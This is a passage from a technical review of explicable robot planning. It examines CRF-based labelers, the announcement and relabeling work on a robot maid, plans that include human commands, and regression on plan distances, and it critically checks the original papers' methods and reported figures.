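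Standard training treats every sample as independent, so with 650 copies of each plan, it counts evidence about weights that don't involve names, such as those for neighboring labels, 650 times. Unless the researchers strengthen the penalty to match, the model can become far too confident. This would affect an average over label probabilities more than the best sequence, which is one argument for the simpler method of using the best sequence.

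Renaming also removes some information. If every block appears equally often in every role, all facts of the form "block X is heavy" end up with the same weight, as do all facts of the form "block X is on block Y". With single facts as features, the labeler can then use the number of stacked blocks, but not whether the heavy block is at the bottom, because that takes two facts about the same block. Features that combine facts could fix this. Sutton and McCallum describe a training method that starts with simple features and gradually adds combinations.

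Swapping object names in a plan while keeping its labels is safe only if people treat the objects as interchangeable. If a program swapped "cup" and "laptop" in plans for Kulkarni and colleagues' delivery robot, the labeler would learn that a laptop on top of a cup is as bad as a cup on top of a laptop.

### Motion and interaction features

Plan features don't describe how the robot moves. A robot that places a block smoothly and one that jerks it into position have the same action and resulting facts, so the labeler gives them the same labels. But the people in the block-stacking test watched videos, and the arm's movement could have influenced their answers.

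In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues propose two further types of feature. Motion features, which they call action features, would describe things like how smoothly the robot moves within an action and from one action to the next. In their example, people might see a robot crossing a river as swimming, pedaling or propelling itself, depending on how it moves. A program could calculate these features given how the robot's motors carry out each action. Sreedharan and colleagues later suggested using the gripper's position and orientation for the same purpose.

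Interaction features would describe the robot's effect on people nearby, for example how far away a person is and what that person is doing during the action. Cameras and laser sensors could supply this information for training and also measure how crowded the workspace is. But a planner has to score a plan before the robot carries it out, when nobody knows where people will be standing. Zhang and colleagues suggest predicting the person's plan and estimating the features from that. Errors in this prediction would add to the labeler's own errors.

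They didn't test either idea. The rover experiment used only plan features, and they mention no motion or interaction features when describing the block-stacking experiment. In the 2017 version, they shorten the proposal to a remark that other features, such as motion, would be easy to add.

### Subgoals, memory and vocabulary

A CRF can assign only the labels that researchers listed in advance. Suppose a rover drives to a charger and the list contains only COLLECT, STORE and OBSERVE. An annotator who understands that the rover needs power has no label for this action, and has to choose a wrong subgoal or leave the label empty. An empty label lowers the explicability score, even though the annotator understood the action and the list lacked a label for it.

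The CRF also has little memory of earlier actions. *Efficiently Inducing Features of Conditional Random Fields* (2012) describes this property of linear chains as a first-order Markov assumption. Given the plan and the previous label, earlier labels add no information about the current one. Zhang and colleagues call their linear-chain CRF "very limited in capturing history information".

The rover's pointless return to location 4 shows how this could go wrong. After the return, the features include "navigate" and "rover at 4", and the rover is carrying resource 1. In another problem, the rover could pick up the same resource at 5 and drive to 4 on its way to the storage area at 3. That drive could have the same features, yet an annotator would label it STORE. Only the preceding label might help the CRF tell the two cases apart, and it doesn't record that the rover was at 4 two steps earlier.

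The linear chain is only partly responsible for this limitation. Sutton and McCallum point out that the features at one step may use observations from any other step, so an engineer could keep the chain and add a feature such as "the rover has returned to where it was two steps ago." This would probably help the model label back-and-forth driving, but a longer loop would need another feature, and somebody has to think of each such pattern in advance.

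The weights also apply only to the words in the training plans. A labeler trained on rovers has a weight for "navigate" but none for "unstack". If none of the features in a new plan has a weight, only the neighbor weights affect the total. In the tower example, a sequence of three "building" labels would then tie with a sequence of three "none" labels for the highest total, 2. The plan's explicability score would be 1 or 0, depending on how the program breaks the tie.

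### Proposed successors

Zhang and colleagues named more general CRFs and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) as directions for future work. Sutton and McCallum describe several general CRFs that would fit this task. A skip-chain CRF adds links between labels that are far apart, and researchers later used one for robot plans. A dynamic CRF can assign several labels at each step without merging them into one, so it could handle the current subgoal and the expected next one as two connected sequences. But exact calculation can become too slow as the number of links grows, so the program may have to approximate.

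An LSTM is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a summary of the earlier steps. It could in principle learn that a rover has gone back and forth without an engineer writing a feature for it. Sreedharan and colleagues list recurrent networks and transformers, the networks behind current language models, among the possible labelers, but they report no experiment with either, and no trained labeler of either type seems to have been published for explicability. Zakershahrak and colleagues kept the CRF for their rescue robot.

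A lack of labeled plans may be part of the reason. A network that can use a whole plan can also memorize 23 of them, and renaming the blocks would not stop it from learning the habits of the few people who labeled the plans. A fair test would need many more human-labeled plans and would compare the network with a CRF that has a few well-chosen features for earlier steps.

*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), the nearest work with transformers, uses a prompt that describes a robot's plan in ordinary sentences and asks a language model to imagine being the human observer. In one case, a robot that has to carry a block to another location tucks in its arms and lowers itself before picking up the block. The model must answer yes or no to whether the whole plan is explicable, then choose a reason from a list. This prompt needs no list of subgoals,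 and the model's vocabulary isn't limited to one domain. But the model gives one answer for the whole plan instead of labeling each action, and the prompt contains no human labels for it to learn from.

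## What changes when people relabel in hindsight or act in the plan?

Gong and Zhang use an example to show that people can change a label after the action is over. Someone asks a household robot for coffee, and the robot goes to the living room instead of the kitchen. The person is puzzled until the robot comes back with the coffee maker, which was in a living-room locker. The person at first gives the trip an empty label, and later counts it as part of making coffee.

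| Action | Label while watching | Label in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the living room | empty | MAKE COFFEE |
| Fetch the coffee maker | MAKE COFFEE | MAKE COFFEE |
| Go to the kitchen | MAKE COFFEE | MAKE COFFEE |
| Make the coffee | MAKE COFFEE | MAKE COFFEE |

This plan's explicability score is 3/4 while the person watches and 1 afterward. The lower score matters if the person might interrupt the robot or repeat the order. The higher score is closer to the person's final opinion of the robot.

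### Links between distant labels

A linear-chain CRF, which connects only neighboring labels, handles this plan badly. It gives each action one label, so if annotators supply both columns of the table, the training data contain contradictory labels for the same trip and features. The model can do no better than give each label about half the probability.

A known label also has less influence on actions further away in the plan. Suppose the only labels are "coffee" and "none", each pair of neighboring actions with the same label adds 1 to the total, and there is no other evidence. If the second action is labeled "coffee", the trip before it has the same label with probability 0.73. If only the fourth action's label is known, the trip shares it with probability 0.55, barely above chance.

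A skip-chain CRF can link the first and fourth labels directly. If that link also adds 1 when they are equal, the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.77. *Piecewise Training for Undirected Models* (2012) describes the original use of these links, finding speakers' names in emails about seminars. The model links identical capitalized words, so evidence about one mention of a name helps label the others.

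Gong and Zhang write the model for robot plans as:

p(labels | plan) = (1/Z) · Πₜ Ψₜ(lₜ, lₜ₋₁, plan) · Π₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ Ψᵤᵥ(lᵤ, lᵥ, plan)

The first product is the linear chain, with one factor for each pair of consecutive labels. The second product has one factor for each link, where u is the inexplicable action and v is an action whose label might explain it. The strength of a link can depend on how far apart the two actions are, because people remember only a limited stretch of what they have seen.

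Most of the seminar emails had so many crossing links that exact training was infeasible. *Mixture-of-Parents Maximum Entropy Markov Models* (2012) reports that exact calculation is infeasible in general unless something restricts the number or placement of the links. Gong and Zhang's links are restricted in placement because they all start at the same inexplicable action. A program can try each possible label for that action in turn, which leaves an ordinary chain each time.

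For training, Gong and Zhang store a relabeled plan as two examples, one with the original label and no link features, and one with the revised label and the link features. The model can then learn that the trip is inexplicable by itself but explicable when a link connects it to a later MAKE COFFEE.

They report no comparison with a linear chain, so it is unclear whether the links help. In their example of relabeling, the robot fetches the coffee maker right after going to the living room, so the two labels are adjacent anyway. A linear chain with a feature that looks one action ahead might have worked just as well there.

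### Choosing an announcement

Gong and Zhang use the model for a robot that keeps its optimal plan and explains the odd parts aloud. Before it starts, the robot labels the whole plan and looks for an action with an empty label. It then searches for a moment to speak and a set of task labels to mention. For each combination it calculates:

s = p(all remaining labels are non-empty | labels before the announcement, announced labels, plan)

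The robot chooses the combination with the highest s. Labels from before the announcement stay fixed because the person has already formed them, and the announced labels stay fixed because the robot has just supplied them.

To save time, Gong and Zhang let the robot speak at most three steps before the puzzling action and mention only the labels of the three actions after it. Their test has two tasks, MAKE COFFEE and CLEAN BATHROOM, so each label can be either task or be left out. That gives 26 possible announcements for each moment, not counting silence, and the search takes a few seconds. A template then turns the result into a sentence of the form "I will [action] in order to achieve [task]". If no announcement makes the action explicable, the robot states what it is about to do.

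This calculation does not require the announcement to be true. Because s takes the announced labels as given, it ignores how unlikely they are. If the trip to the living room would make more sense to the person as part of cleaning the bathroom, the robot could announce that it is cleaning the bathroom even though it is fetching the coffee maker. Limiting the search to tasks that the later actions serve would prevent this.

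The template can also leave out the information the person needs. *Robot Signaling its Intentions in Human-Robot Teaming*, a shorter workshop paper by Gong and Zhang (2018), gives the example of the robot saying "I am gonna move to the living room to fetch the coffee maker". With only two task labels, the template would produce something like "I will go to the living room in order to make coffee". The person already knows the robot is supposed to make coffee, but still doesn't know that the coffee maker is in the living room.

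### The robot-maid test

The simulated maid had to make coffee and clean the bathroom. The bedroom and bathroom doors could be locked, and the keys, vacuum cleaner, coffee maker and beans could be in any room. Participants didn't know where anything was. Each condition had 20 participants, with 16 scenarios per person. Announcements lowered the average number of questioned actions per plan from 3.03 to 2.48, compared with 1.75 random actions per plan.

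Participants questioned 18 percent fewer actions with announcements than without. If they caught every random action, they also questioned 1.28 valid actions per plan without announcements and 0.73 with them, a drop of 43 percent. But the averages don't show which actions people questioned. Announcements might have led some participants to accept random actions, which would lower the count while making people worse at spotting mistakes. Separate counts for random and valid actions would show whether this happened.

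The workshop paper had reported a similar drop, from 1.60 to 0.99, in a preliminary test with a slightly different house. Neither test included a robot that announced every action, so we don't know how much Gong and Zhang's search for what to announce and when contributed to the drop. They expect constant announcements to tire people, which is plausible.

The evidence for relabeling is weaker still, because a rule produced all the training labels, including the revised ones. Every action in the training plans served the goal, so the rule eventually gave each puzzling action a task label. The model therefore had no training examples of actions that stay puzzling, although the test contained random actions of this kind. Participants judged each action as it appeared, and the results include no revised judgments, so the study provides no data on how often people change a label or how long they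 take to do it.

*Order Matters* (2020), from the same laboratory, gives some indirect support. It reports that in moderately and highly complex tasks, people rethink a plan while hearing an explanation rather than waiting until the end. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) splits a long explanation into parts, which the robot gives while carrying out the plan. Neither result shows that people relabel an earlier action when the robot gives no explanation.

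### Plans with human actions

In the rescue task of Zakershahrak and colleagues, the person also takes part in the plan. She sits in a command center with a floor plan from before the disaster and clicks on the locations the robot should visit. The robot can sense blocked paths she doesn't know about. When it takes a longer route to avoid them, she may watch it more closely and send new commands, which change what the robot does next.

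The robot therefore uses the robot model and an approximate model of the person to make a composite plan of its own actions and the commands it predicts. It looks for a composite plan that has a low cost and is close to the joint plan the person expects. A CRF labels the plan, using the human actions as context. If the person gives an unexpected command, the robot plans again, and the new plan begins with the actions already carried out so that the CRF can take them into account.

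To decide which unfinished plan to extend, the planner adds the cost so far, g, to an estimate for the rest, h:

h = (1 − F) · |path + rp| · |rp| + |rp|

Here rp is a relaxed plan, a rough plan for the remaining actions that the planner gets by solving a simplified version of the problem. The bars stand for the number of actions, and F is the explicability score of the path so far followed by rp. Since (1 − F) times the length of this combined plan is its number of inexplicable actions, k, the formula becomes:

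h = |rp| · (k + 1)

Suppose two unfinished plans each have six actions, and every action costs 1. The first needs four more actions to reach the goal and has two inexplicable actions overall, so h is 4 · 3 = 12 and the total is 18. The second needs seven more actions but has no inexplicable ones, so h is 7 and the total is 13. The planner extends the second plan first, even though it needs more actions to reach the goal.

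The penalty for an inexplicable action shrinks as the plan gets closer to the goal. One such action adds 10 to the total when ten actions remain, 1 when one remains, and nothing at the goal. The search therefore compares finished plans on cost alone. The formula also has no α to weight explicability against cost. It may guide the search toward explicable plans, but it doesn't guarantee the best plan under Zakershahrak and colleagues' original objective.

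### Four test problems

Zakershahrak and colleagues trained the CRF on 34 recorded runs from 16 problems and tested the planner on four other problems. Each map had four locations to visit and some obstacles the person could not see. They compared their planner with Fast Forward (FF), an ordinary planner that ignores explicability.

| Test problem | FF planner | Explicable planner | Gain over FF |
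|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.714 | about 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.757 | about 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| All actions together | 0.672 | 0.820 | about 0.15 |

They also scored the plans that resulted when people directed a robot running FF. These human plans had an overall score of 0.811.

The planners tie on two of the four problems, so the explicable planner's whole advantage comes from the other two. The overall scores exaggerate that advantage somewhat because they pool the actions of all four plans, which gives long plans more weight. Weighting the problems equally gives averages of 0.747 for FF and 0.818 for the explicable planner, which cuts the gap from about 0.15 to about 0.07.

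Zakershahrak and colleagues report a 0.1% difference between their planner and the human plans, but the scores of 0.820 and 0.811 differ by 0.9 percentage points. The 13.9% gap they report between FF and the human plans does match the scores, so the 0.1% is probably a mistake. Their 2019 version repeats it. The correct difference is still small, but four problems are too few to show that the planner does as well as people.

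Human commands always count as explicable, so they may also account for some of the advantage over FF. Zakershahrak and colleagues see the explicable plan as similar to the human plan in how people change their commands when something unforeseen happens. Scoring the robot's actions alone would show how much the commands contribute.

It is also unclear whether people or the trained CRF labeled the test plans. If the CRF did, the same model guided the planner and judged the result, so the planner could get a high score by exploiting the model's mistakes. Zakershahrak and colleagues leave it to later studies with people to test whether explicable plans reduce replanning or make the person's work easier.

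### Expectations that change during a plan

*Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) drops the assumption that an observer's expectations stay the same throughout a plan. Someone who sees a robot fly will expect it to fly again when that is useful. The planner starts with a list of robot features the observer may not know about. Four features give 16 possible mental models, and the planner updates the probability of each one after every action. An action scores highly if the likely models would lead the observer to expect it at that point, and the plan's score is the average of its actions' scores.

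A robot can use its early actions to change what an observer expects of it. In Hanni and Zhang's rescue example, the robot avoids a long corridor near a fire. The observer concludes that the robot is sensitive to heat, so a later detour around the fire no longer seems strange.

The paper's formula updates the observer's beliefs based on an action before scoring that action. A robot that suddenly flies therefore gets some credit for an action that had just surprised the observer, so the score resembles a label given in hindsight. But the formula doesn't revise the scores of earlier actions, so the trip to the living room would keep its low score even after the robot returned with the coffee maker.

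In three of four block-stacking problems, the active plan had the same cost and score as the cost-optimal plan. In the fourth, it had the same cost but a higher score, 0.437 against 0.388. Hanni and Zhang then showed 60 online workers, 20 per schedule, the schedule of a taxi that had to pick up four guests. Distant guests paid double, and the workers initially believed that traffic was light, although it was heavy.

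| Schedule | Payoff | Active explicability score |
|---|---|---|
| Best payoff | 5.2 | 0.123 |
| Expected in light traffic | −2.4 | 0.161 |
| Active | 4.2 | 0.143 |

The active schedule led participants to believe that traffic was heavy, while the schedule that suited light traffic misled them. Participants also reported a lower workload with the active schedule than with the best-payoff schedule (p = 0.016) or the expected one (p = 0.064). The second difference counts as significant only because Hanni and Zhang set the threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05.

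Each group saw a single schedule, so the differences may come from those particular pickups. The participants also answered questions about traffic, not about whether each pickup made sense. The study is good evidence that people change their beliefs as a plan unfolds, but it doesn't test a score learned from people's labels, because Hanni and Zhang calculated the scores from mental models they specified themselves.

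The laboratory's later work adds safety to explicability. In *Safe Explicable Planning*, Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024) look for behavior that balances objectives from several models, and they test their method in simulation and on a physical robot. In *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025) extend the idea to agents that learn how to behave, whose risk has to stay low during and after learning.

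## How does regression on plan distances predict a score?

*Explicable Robot Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) is another version of the preprint with the lane-changing car. Its method starts from the plan the observer expected, whereas a conditional random field predicts labels without working out that plan. It measures the distance between the robot's plan and the expected plan in actions, causal links and states, then fits a regression that predicts people's scores from these three distances.

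### Writing the mental model

A planner generated the car's training plans from the robot model. The drivers who scored those plans also answered the questionnaire about how the car should behave. A domain modeler, the person who writes the PDDL files, turned the majority's answers into a mental model.

The modeler had to do some interpretation to turn answers into preconditions. Sixteen of the 20 drivers agreed that the car should stay in the center of its lane unless it is changing lanes. The modeler concluded from this that the car should not accelerate or slow down while it squeezes into another lane, and added preconditions to prevent it, although the question doesn't mention speed. The new preconditions also fit poorly with another answer, since 15 drivers wanted the car to slow down when it swerves off center.

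A bigger problem is that the reported preference at four-way stops conflicts with the vote tally. Drivers chose between a car that always waits for the intersection to clear and a car that goes when its turn comes. Kulkarni and colleagues write that the answers favored going in turn, so the modeler replaced the robot model's three waiting actions with a single general one. But their tally shows 15 votes for waiting and 5 for going in turn. Either the tally's two columns are reversed, or the modeler chose the behavior that only a quarter of the drivers wanted. In the second case, the expected plans at stop signs would be wrong for most of those drivers.

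The two models also used different names for some actions, so the modeler had to write a table matching the names. Without it, a program would count every renamed action as a difference between the plans. The table can also hide differences. If it matches all three waiting actions to the general one, a car that waits three times has the same set of actions as a car that waits once.

For the delivery robot there was no questionnaire, and the expert based the mental model on what people usually expect of robots with a similar build.

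### Three plan distances

The three measures come from research on planners that offer a choice of different plans. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, a 2023 paper on the same problem, traces them to work by Srivastava and colleagues in 2007. They measure how much plans differ from each other and were not designed to measure how surprising a plan is.

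The action distance compares the sets of actions in the two plans:

action distance = 1 − |A(robot) ∩ A(expected)| / |A(robot) ∪ A(expected)|

A(robot) and A(expected) are the sets of distinct actions in the robot's plan and the expected plan. The numerator is the number of actions that occur in both plans, and the denominator is the number that occur in at least one.

The causal-link distance has the same form, with C standing for a plan's set of causal links:

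causal-link distance = 1 − |C(robot) ∩ C(expected)| / |C(robot) ∪ C(expected)|

A causal link consists of an action, a fact that the action makes true, and a later action that needs this fact. For example, loading a resource makes "the rover has the resource" true, and storing the resource requires it. Kulkarni and colleagues count a link only when the second action comes immediately after the first. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* gives the usual definition, which allows any number of actions in between. Under the narrower definition, a plan in which the rover loads a resource, drives to the storage area and stores the resource has no link between loading and storing.

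The state-sequence distance compares the plans step by step:

state-sequence distance = (1/n) · [ Σₖ d(rₖ, eₖ) + (n − m) ]

Here n is the number of actions in the longer plan and m the number in the shorter one. The sum runs over k from 1 to m, where rₖ and eₖ are the states after action k in the robot's plan and the expected plan. The distance d between two states is 1 minus the fraction of their facts that they share. Each extra step in the longer plan adds the maximum difference of 1.

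Kulkarni and colleagues illustrate the measures with a robot crossing a five-by-five grid from (1, 1) to (5, 4). Some cells have glass floors, which reflect light and force the robot to use special sensors at a higher cost. The observer doesn't know this and expects the shortest route.

| Step | Robot's position | Expected position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (3, 3) |
| 3 | (2, 4) | (4, 4) |
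| 4 | (3, 5) | (5, 4) |
| 5 | (4, 4) | none |
| 6 | (5, 4) | none |

Together the plans contain seven different moves, three of which they share, so the action distance is 4/7. Each move makes the next one possible, which gives the robot's plan five links and the expected plan three. The plans share only the link between their last two moves, so the causal-link distance is 6/7. Kulkarni and colleagues give the state-sequence distance as 4/5, but they leave the goal out of both lists of positions, and including it gives 5/6.

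Both routes pass through (4, 4), but the robot gets there two steps late. The state-sequence distance compares only states with the same step number, so it doesn't count this shared position as a match.

### Signaling too late

One distance is not enough to predict a score. In the lane change, the action distance between signaling before the three squeezes and signaling after them is 0, because action distance ignores order.

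For the state-sequence distance, suppose the only facts in each state are the car's position, from 0 in the old lane to 3 in the new one, and whether the signal is on.

| Step | Robot's plan | Expected plan | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position 1 | Position 0, signal on | 1 |
| 2 | Position 2 | Position 1, signal on | 1 |
| 3 | Position 3 | Position 2, signal on | 1 |
| 4 | Position 3, signal on | Position 3, signal on | 0 |

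The average over the four states is 0.75, so this measure registers the difference that the action distance misses.

The state-sequence distance is also sensitive to differences that hardly matter. Suppose the car accelerates a little, signals, and then squeezes three times. Few drivers would object, but every step after the acceleration comes one place too late. With the same two facts, the distance is 0.70, almost as high as for the late signal.

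The causal links distinguish these two cases, provided the mental model makes the signal a precondition of the first squeeze. The expected plan then has three links, one from the signal to the first squeeze and one from each squeeze to the next. Signaling late breaks one of these links, while accelerating first breaks none.

| Robot's plan | Action distance | Causal-link distance | State-sequence distance |
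|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, three squeezes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three squeezes, signal | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Three squeezes, no signal | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Accelerate, signal, three squeezes | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 |

The causal-link distance doesn't always add this much. In an example from *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011), two three-action plans differ in one action. Their action distance is 0.5 and their causal-link distance is 4/7 (about 0.57), so the two measures give nearly the same information.

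Other plan distances would behave differently. *Order Matters* includes the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of edits that turn one sequence into another. Moving the late signal to the front takes two edits and removing the acceleration takes one, so the plan with the late signal is sensibly ranked as farther from the expected plan. But adding a missing signal also takes one edit, so a car that never signals would be as close to the expected plan as one that accelerates first.

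The same paper has an action distance that counts how often each action occurs. This would help with the padding problem, because an action set lists each action only once, so a rover that drives back and forth between two locations five times has the same set as one that does so once. The state-sequence distance does count the extra steps, but it counts useful extra steps in the same way.

### From distances to a score

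The regression has to learn how much each kind of difference matters to people. Its simplest form is linear:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁ · action distance + b₂ · causal-link distance + b₃ · state-sequence distance

Training chooses the four numbers b₀ to b₃ that bring the predictions closest to the annotators' scores. With invented values of 1, −0.2, −0.9 and 0, the late signal gets 0.70, the missing signal 0.65 and the early acceleration 0.96. A regression could therefore learn to give no weight to the delay of one step and most weight to the broken causal link, if the training plans include enough cases of both.

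Kulkarni and colleagues call the learned function the "explicability distance", which is misleading because its output is a predicted explicability score. They introduce it as a quantity that gets smaller as a plan becomes more explicable. But they train it to predict the share of actions that annotators accept, so it increases with explicability, and their planner looks for the plan with the highest value. A plan identical to the expected one should have plan distances of 0 and an "explicability distance" close to 1.

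The annotators label single actions, but the regression learns only from the share of actions they accepted in each plan. It can predict a score of 0.75 for the late signal without indicating which action people will reject. A robot designed to announce its odd actions in advance, like Gong and Zhang's maid, could not use the regression to identify them.

Kulkarni and colleagues found that linear regression fitted their data poorly, so they tried several alternatives. A decision tree splits the training plans into groups by tests such as whether the state-sequence distance is above 0.5. It then gives a new plan the average score of the training plans in the group it falls into. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random resample of the data and choosing from a random selection of the distances at each split. The random forest gave the best results in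 both domains.

A random forest can represent combinations that a linear formula cannot, for example that a changed state sequence matters only when a causal link is also broken. But the method doesn't force the predicted score to fall as the distances grow, although Sreedharan and colleagues assume in their book that explicability always falls with distance. A few unusual training plans could lead the forest to predict a higher score for a slightly larger distance, and a planner that maximizes the predicted score would then choose plans whose scores this error inflates.

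### The training data

The car's training set had 40 plans for 16 problems, and some of the plans were deliberately inexplicable. Twenty licensed drivers scored the plans. Nineteen scored eight each and one scored seven, giving 159 samples. Four drivers scored each plan, except for one plan that must have had three. The samples therefore contain at most 40 different sets of distances.

The reported numbers for the delivery robot are inconsistent. Kulkarni and colleagues write that they created 20 plans for each of 13 problems and that two people labeled each plan, which resulted in 40 training samples. But 20 plans per problem would give 260 plans and 520 ratings. There were most likely 20 plans in total, since two ratings of each would give 40 samples and the paper mentions that some problems had more than one plan. If so, the regression was trained on ratings of 20 plans.

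### How good is the fit?

R² is the share of the variation in the scores that a regression accounts for. It is 100% if every prediction is exact, and 0% if the predictions are no better than always giving the average score. For the car, Kulkarni and colleagues report:

| Regression | R² | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50.2% | 3.32% | 14.5% |
| Ridge | 53.66% | 3.09% | 14.45% |
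| AdaBoost | 61.31% | 2.58% | 12.76% |
| Decision tree | 74.79% | 1.68% | 5.7% |
| Random forest | 90.45% | 0.63% | 4.4% |

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. AdaBoost trains a series of models, each trained with more emphasis on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. For the delivery robot, the random forest had an R² of 75.29% and ridge regression had an R² of 31.42%.

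Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the relationship between the distances and the scores is probably not linear, and that their model predicts scores with high accuracy. The first conclusion may be right, but the second depends on which data they used to calculate R², and they don't describe testing the model on held-out plans, which are plans not used in training. A random forest can come close to memorizing 40 plans. If they tested it on the plans it was trained on, it would fit the scores much better than a linear formula even if the distances had little to do with explicability.

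The errors in the table may have been measured on held-out ratings after all, because ridge regression has a lower error than ordinary linear regression. Ordinary linear regression finds the linear formula with the lowest possible squared error on its training data, so ridge regression on the same distances cannot do better there. The other possibility is that the ridge regression had additional inputs, such as squares of the distances.

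Testing the forest on held-out ratings would not show whether it can score new plans, because ratings of the same plan share the same three distances. If Kulkarni and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the 159 ratings, each held-out rating would have a more than 99% chance of sharing its plan with at least one rating in the training set. The forest could then predict the held-out rating from other drivers' ratings of that plan. This would test whether drivers agree with each other, but a planner needs scores for plans that nobody has rated.

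Disagreement between drivers also limits how high R² can go. A plan's distances are the same for everyone who rates it, so the regression has to predict one score for all four drivers, and the best prediction is the average of their scores. Suppose three drivers accept every action in a four-action plan and the fourth rejects one, so the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75. Predicting the average leaves a mean squared error of about 0.012, or 1.2%. The random forest's reported error over all the ratings is about half that.

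If the forest had to predict individual ratings, the drivers must have agreed almost perfectly. This is possible, especially if the plans were long enough for one disputed action to make little difference. In a ten-action plan, the same disagreement leaves an error of only about 0.2%. But such close agreement would be surprising from people who split 9 to 11 on two of the eight questions about how the car should drive. Kulkarni and colleagues may instead have fitted the forest to each plan's average score, which would remove the disagreement but leave only 40 samples.

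A better test would hold out all the plans for one problem, train on the other 15 problems, and repeat for each problem. Holding out single plans would be less strict, because plans for the same problem may share an expected plan and have similar distances. With only 16 problems the result would be uncertain, but it would measure how well the regression predicts scores for new problems, which is how a planner would use it. Until someone runs this test, the 90.45% is best read as evidence that the three distances can describe the drivers' ratings of these 40 plans.

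### Which plan did the observer have in mind?

Even a perfectly fitted regression would depend on comparing the robot's plan with the same plan the person compares it with. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which plan that is without knowing the person's distance measure, so the nearest expected plan is only a stand-in.

This makes the method circular, because the program has to choose the closest expected plan before the regression has learned which differences matter to people. The book's solution is to add the separate distances together with equal weights.

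Suppose the robot's plan has an action distance of 0.1, a causal-link distance of 0.2 and a state-sequence distance of 0.7 from one expected plan. Its distances from a second expected plan are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The sums are 1.0 and 1.1, so the program chooses the first plan. If people care mainly about the sequence of states, they would see the second plan as much closer to the robot's behavior. But the regression receives only the first plan's distances, so it would learn from a state-sequence distance of 0.7 instead of 0.1.

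Choosing the closest plan also means that a robot's distances are 0 if it follows any plan that is optimal under the mental model. In the darkened room, closing the blinds and switching off the lights may both be optimal, so a robot that closes the blinds has distances of 0 even if the person expected it to go to the light switch. This is harmless if people accept any sensible way of doing a task. But if some of them expect one particular way, their lower scores will act as noise in the regression, because the distances don't reflect what they expected.

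### What else could the robot have done?

*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* raises a different objection. Distance from an expected plan may not determine explicability, even if the program has found the right plan, because the number of better plans the robot passed over also matters. A detour is less surprising when it is almost the only alternative to the direct route than when several shorter detours were available.

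The argument assumes an observer who thinks the robot usually chooses low-cost plans but sometimes makes mistakes. Under the mental model, the probability of a plan is proportional to e^(−β · cost), where β sets how reliably the robot prefers lower-cost plans. Suppose β is 1, the lowest-cost plan costs 4, and the robot chooses a plan that costs 6. If these are the only two plans, the robot's plan has a probability of about 0.12. If there are also three plans that cost 5, its probability falls to about 0.06, even though the plan and its distance from the lowest-cost plan are the same.

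The observer weighs the mental model against an unknown one, under which all behaviors are equally likely. Suppose the observer initially gives the unknown model a probability of 0.1, and that it gives the robot's plan a probability of 0.1 as well. After seeing the plan, the observer gives the mental model a probability of 0.91 if there were two plans to choose from and 0.84 if there were five, so the same plan is less explicable when there are five.

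A small experiment supports the idea. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, saw two nearly identical maps with a robot's route drawn on each, and rated each route from 0 (completely expected) to 10 (completely surprising). The average rating was 8.227 on the map with more possible routes to the goal and 7.591 on the other (p = 0.0401).

The difference of 0.64 points is in the predicted direction, but it comes from 22 people and one pair of maps, and the p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference is also small, at about 6% of the scale, compared with the linear regression's average error of 14.5% for the car.

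The excluded responses may be a bigger problem for regression on plan distances. The researchers asked 34 workers to describe the route they expected, and excluded the 12 who did not describe a straight line, which was the optimal plan. Some of the 12 may have misunderstood the question or answered carelessly. But if even a few really expected another route on such a simple map, it is risky to assume that people expect the optimal plan in more complicated tasks.

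### Is the approximation good enough?

Sreedharan and colleagues reply in the book that the approximation is often a reasonable guide for a planner. A planner chooses between plans for the same task, so the scores can be wrong as long as they rank the plans roughly correctly. Test participants preferred the car's more explicable plans to its cost-optimal ones, which suggests that the ranking was often right.

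The reply also partly weakens the Bayesian objection. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) shows that a distance based on cost follows from the Bayesian account in the special case where the observer has only one specific model of the robot and judges the plan as a whole. For a single task, the available plans are then the same whichever plan the robot chooses. The number of available plans affects each plan's probability but not how the plans rank, so the plan with the lowest cost under the mental model is still the most explicable.

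The objection matters more for training. Kulkarni and colleagues combined ratings from 16 problems, and some of those problems presumably had many good plans while others had few. Two plans with identical distances could then deserve different scores, but the regression has to give them the same one. Because the mental model is written down, a program could count the plans that are better than the robot's under that model and add that number as a fourth input to the regression. This would directly test whether the effect is large enough to matter for a planner.

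## Do planners that use a learned score produce plans people find more explicable?

In three small tests, with a block-stacking robot, a simulated car and a delivery robot, people found plans from planners that used a learned score more explicable than cost-optimal plans. But a planner that searches harder for high scores is also more likely to find plans that the learned model overrates.

### Choosing among finished plans

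The simplest method is to let an ordinary planner produce several plans, score each one and carry out the best. Zhang and colleagues suggest using plans whose cost is close to the optimum, or plans that differ widely by measures such as the plan distances. The labeler works with complete plans, so it has the same features as in training. But the method can only choose among the candidates. If every candidate avoids lifting the heavy block, all of them may look strange to someone who doesn't know which block is heavy.

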